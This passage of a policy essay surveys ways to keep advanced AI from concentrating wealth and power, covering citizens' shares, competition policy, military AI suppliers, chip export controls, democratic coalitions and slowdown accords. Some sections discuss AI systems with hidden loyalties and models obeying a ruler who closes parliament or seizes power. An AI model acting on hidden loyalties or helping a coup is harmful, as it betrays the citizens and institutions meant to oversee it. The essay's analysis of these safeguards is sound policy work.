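Huang and Manning would rather spread ownership before AI wealth becomes concentrated, an approach they call "predistribution". A national fund could buy shares in AI companies, or companies that benefited from publicly funded research could give up some of their shares. A haulage company might give its drivers shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries. People who owned part of the AI economy would still have an income if they lost their wages.

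A 2025 American law already gives some citizens shares, though not specifically in AI companies. The government offers $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in funds that track the stock market. At a return of 7% a year after inflation, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. That is far too little to live on, but a later government could pay in more.

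Huang and Manning's main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and guaranteed their home and business loans. It helped create a large middle class, but its benefits mostly followed the existing distribution of power. In Mississippi in 1947, Black veterans received only two of the more than 3,200 loans the government guaranteed. The education was valuable because employers wanted educated workers. If AI did nearly all the work, shares would probably keep their value better than skills, so the training that Huang and Manning also recommend would help less.

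Who holds the shares also matters, because a government that holds them can cut the payments. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised full dividends. A government that voters couldn't remove could use the same power over payments to punish a whole city for a protest.

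Income from the state relieves poverty but leaves people dependent on whoever controls the payments. Shares held in individual accounts would make them less dependent, but people who needed money might sell their shares cheaply, as many Russians did in the 1990s. A country could prevent this by forbidding sales and letting people spend only the dividends. It would still need courts that could stop the government from seizing the accounts, so citizens' shares can support democratic institutions but not replace them.

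### Competition policy

Carvalho thinks competition regulators should again consider how much of the economy one person or company controls. Since the 1970s they have mostly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for example by raising prices. The senators who passed America's first federal competition law in 1890 also feared that a few industrialists would gain too much political power.

This control can be invisible in the market shares of a single industry. Suppose someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The buyer has spent $51 billion and controls companies worth a combined $300 billion, but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. If all 111 companies were in different industries, an ordinary market-share test might not reveal a problem.

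Breaking up an AI company could divide control over its systems without making wealth more equal. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining, into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller, its largest shareholder, became even richer as shares in the new companies rose in value. Breaking up an AI company could still make a coup harder, because a plotter would need the help of several companies.

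Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying against such a policy, so citizens might have to rely on rival members of the elite to support it. Competition can also conflict with safety. Companies in a close race have less time to test their models, but strict safety rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

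### Tools that keep people productive

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose building AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. For example, a small business could train a model on its local knowledge and run it on its own computers. People would keep their bargaining power for longer, and more of them could acquire a stake in the AI economy before their work lost its value.

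Employers will choose AI tools that assist workers only while this is cheaper than full automation. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, and a $5,000 AI tool lets her do the work of two people. The work one person used to do then costs $32,500. If an AI system can do that much work alone for $20,000, her employer has a strong reason to replace her, and keeping her would require a subsidy or a legal restriction.

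Drago and Laine accept that their approach only gains time. In 2025, when METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, they expected it to be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At the more recent doubling time of about four months, the same progress would take roughly four years. They would also prohibit AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that people would remain the owners even after they stopped being useful as workers.

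Spreading powerful AI widely could help terrorists as well as small businesses. Drago and Laine therefore want governments to pay for defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring of wastewater for new diseases. They fear that without such defences, a major disaster would lead governments to centralise AI, with broad public support.

### Limits on who can command AI

Other safeguards would make it harder for a president or company executive to misuse AI that already exists. Forethought suggests training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for hidden loyalties, and restricting even senior executives' access to them. It also suggests having several branches of government oversee military AI and several companies supply it.

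Using several suppliers makes it less likely that most of the force is disloyal, but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each company's system has a 10% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, independent of the others. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole force is disloyal. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the force, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 27%, but the chance that at least two are falls to about 3%. Using three suppliers therefore makes the country safer if the loyal forces can stop the disloyal ones, but less safe if a third of the force is enough to seize the capital.

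An AI system that always follows the law can also fail as a safeguard if a ruler changes the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. AI systems trained to obey every valid law might have obeyed whatever that cabinet decreed. Developers could instead train AI to protect the constitution, but then they would have to decide what it required, which would give them a great deal of power.

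Many existing safeguards don't bind the person at the top. American missile crews need at least two officers to launch a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can order a launch. A rule requiring two people to approve unusual military orders to AI would help most if one of them did not owe their job to the president. Forethought also suggests that major new laws should expire unless legislators renew them. If an emergency power over military AI lapsed after a year, a would-be dictator would need to win another vote to keep it.

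Carvalho would choose some members of the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens did for many public offices. Suppose a wealthy group controls 260 of a parliament's 500 seats. If the country filled 100 seats by lot and the group kept its share of the other 400, it would control 208 and need 43 of the randomly chosen members for a majority. The group could still try to bribe them, and inexperienced members might rely heavily on AI advice. Ireland has used randomly chosen assemblies to consider difficult issues such as abortion, but they could only make recommendations.

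### Helping poorer countries to keep up

Poorer countries would be harder to dominate if they had AI of their own. In *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023), Gruver-Barr and LaForge propose an international fund to help poor countries obtain data, infrastructure and finance for AI. The fund would be modelled on Gavi, which has helped vaccinate nearly 900 million children in developing countries. Huang and Manning add that AI companies could charge lower prices in poor countries.

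Rich countries might not pay for this. Gruver-Barr and LaForge point out that these countries have fallen billions of dollars short of their climate finance promises. AI is also harder to provide than vaccines, because a vaccinated child usually stays protected for years, while a data centre needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips.

Unlike a vaccine, donated AI can help a government find its opponents. Many poor countries are autocracies or weak democracies, which are already the most likely to buy AI surveillance systems. A donor could reduce the danger by keeping the models on its own computers and cutting off governments that misused them. But this would give the donor the same power that makes dependence on foreign AI dangerous. Handing over the chips and models would make the country more independent, but the donor could no longer cut off a government that misused them.

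Whether donors should share AI technology with a country probably depends on the use. Sharing a model that reads X-rays carries little risk in almost any country. Large computing clusters are more dangerous because a government can easily use them for surveillance. Donors could reserve clusters for countries with independent courts, although this would widen the gap between democracies and the poorest autocracies.

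Carvalho is more concerned about rich democracies that depend on the United States. He wants them to develop their own "sovereign" AI, as Britain and France developed their own nuclear weapons. Denmark, Japan and several others have started building supercomputers for this purpose, but mostly with chips from the American company Nvidia. He argues that the United States would benefit too, since one cyberattack or energy crisis would be less likely to disable the whole alliance.

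### Sharing the benefits of a joint project

Countries would have less reason to race for AGI if the winner had promised to share its benefits and respect their independence. William MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. This is a good argument for a government that wants prosperity, but it is less likely to persuade one that wants to dominate others.

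The winner might also break its promise, like the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Inspectors could check how many chips a country was using, but they couldn't force a rival with superintelligence to honour a treaty. Partners would be safer if they kept control of something the leader needed. MacAskill therefore suggests that Japan and Germany build factories for the most advanced chips.

He also proposes that several countries develop AGI together. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that created the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with temporary agreements in 1964 and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made other countries more willing to join under American leadership. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreements limited any member to 40%. A similar arrangement for AGI would have to reduce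 the leading country's control before the AGI became so powerful that the leader no longer needed the other members.

MacAskill thinks a project that includes China is politically infeasible at present, though he notes that enemies have become allies before. A project without China could include more countries than a purely American one and make more credible promises to the rest of the world, but it might convince China's leaders that they had to race.

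### Export controls on chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead in computing power, which would shrink if Chinese companies could buy the same hardware. They have probably slowed Chinese AI, but Chinese models have still stayed within months of American ones.

In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Among other conditions, a seller can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. President Trump defended such sales in November, telling reporters, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not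 a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

Chinese companies had also been renting the use of chips they weren't allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how imports of AI chips surged in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres rented computing power to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

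A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model on all 14,000.

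The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

The November rule also shows how controls on one country can widen gaps between others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because companies there might pass them on. American companies that report their shipments are exempt, so an American cloud provider can build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can. This could leave Brazil with plenty of AI but little control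 over it. The rule is still much narrower than the Biden administration's plan to require licences for advanced AI chips going to every country, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn.

### A democratic coalition that keeps its lead

Some people accept wider gaps between countries to keep autocracies behind. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated and might eventually accept the same offer.

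Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead of its rivals, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for several months to fix a dangerous model. He expected the US government to take charge of a single secret project to build superintelligence.

The coalition's opponents may overestimate how likely its members are to stay democratic. Suppose each of five democracies has a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. If one of them controls the coalition's AI, the chance that an authoritarian government ends up controlling it is also 10%. If all five have equal control and any three can stop the others, the coalition fails only if at least three become authoritarian, and the chance of that is just under 1%. Real democracies influence one another, so the benefit would be smaller.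 The United States also has far more computing power than its allies, which makes equal control unlikely unless the allies build much more computing power.

A coalition seeking military superiority would also frighten the countries it excluded. They might speed up their own AI development, sabotage the coalition's data centres or attack before its lead became decisive. Amodei's offer to share the benefits could reduce this danger, but the Chinese Communist Party would be very unlikely to accept it if doing so meant giving up power.

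The case for a coalition of democracies is strongest if its members can check one another and it limits itself to preventing conquest. Without a coalition, a more tightly controlled autocracy might take the lead in AI. But if the United States led and the other democracies merely followed, the world would be relying on American elections and courts.

### One project or several

Centralising AI development in a single project could avoid the pressure to release unsafe models before a competitor does, but it would also give a usurper just one organisation to capture. Suppose five competing developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, so the chance of at least one accident is about 14%. If a single careful project had a 2% chance, centralising would cut the risk of an accident by 12 percentage points. If an accident and a permanent dictatorship were equally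 bad, centralising would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 12 points. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

Drago and Laine oppose Aschenbrenner's project because it would give one government control over both the most powerful technology and most of the economy. They compare it to the "dictatorship of the proletariat", which communists expected to be temporary but which gave Stalin the means to rule by terror. Many people who worry about accidents still favour some central control, and the public would probably support them after a disaster.

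Several compromises could reduce both risks. MacAskill prefers a leading country that divides power among its companies, a coalition of democracies with balanced power, or a fully global project. Developers could also share safety research and accept the same inspectors while keeping their models separate. The companies would still be under pressure to move quickly, but no single theft or coup would capture all their models.

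### Slowing down

A slower pace would give governments more time to tax new fortunes, build safeguards and negotiate. In September 2026, Amodei called for a global slowdown in developing advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Trump supported continued development and said the United States could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

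Each country fears that if it slows down, the other will keep going. MacAskill thinks agreement is possible anyway, because leaders who already have power have little reason to risk it in a sudden upheaval. Countries could start with limits on new power stations or chip production, which are easier to monitor than software. They could also agree to limits on claiming resources in space that would take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But if American models are only about seven months ahead, the United States can't pause alone for much longer than that without losing its lead.

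On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

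These controls could reduce accidents and might reveal some hidden loyalties. They don't require any company to slow down, and they mainly address models that behave in unexpected ways. They might not stop a model from helping a president close parliament on his orders, because the model might be working as its makers intended.

The United States and China also agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control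 of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

Such a rule could help prevent coups as well as accidental wars, because a human officer can refuse an illegal order. It would do little good if one loyal officer could approve the actions of 10,000 drones. A useful agreement would have to specify how many people must approve a decision and how much time they have to consider it. Each country would also need a way to check that the other was complying, but neither army is likely to want foreign inspectors in its command centres.
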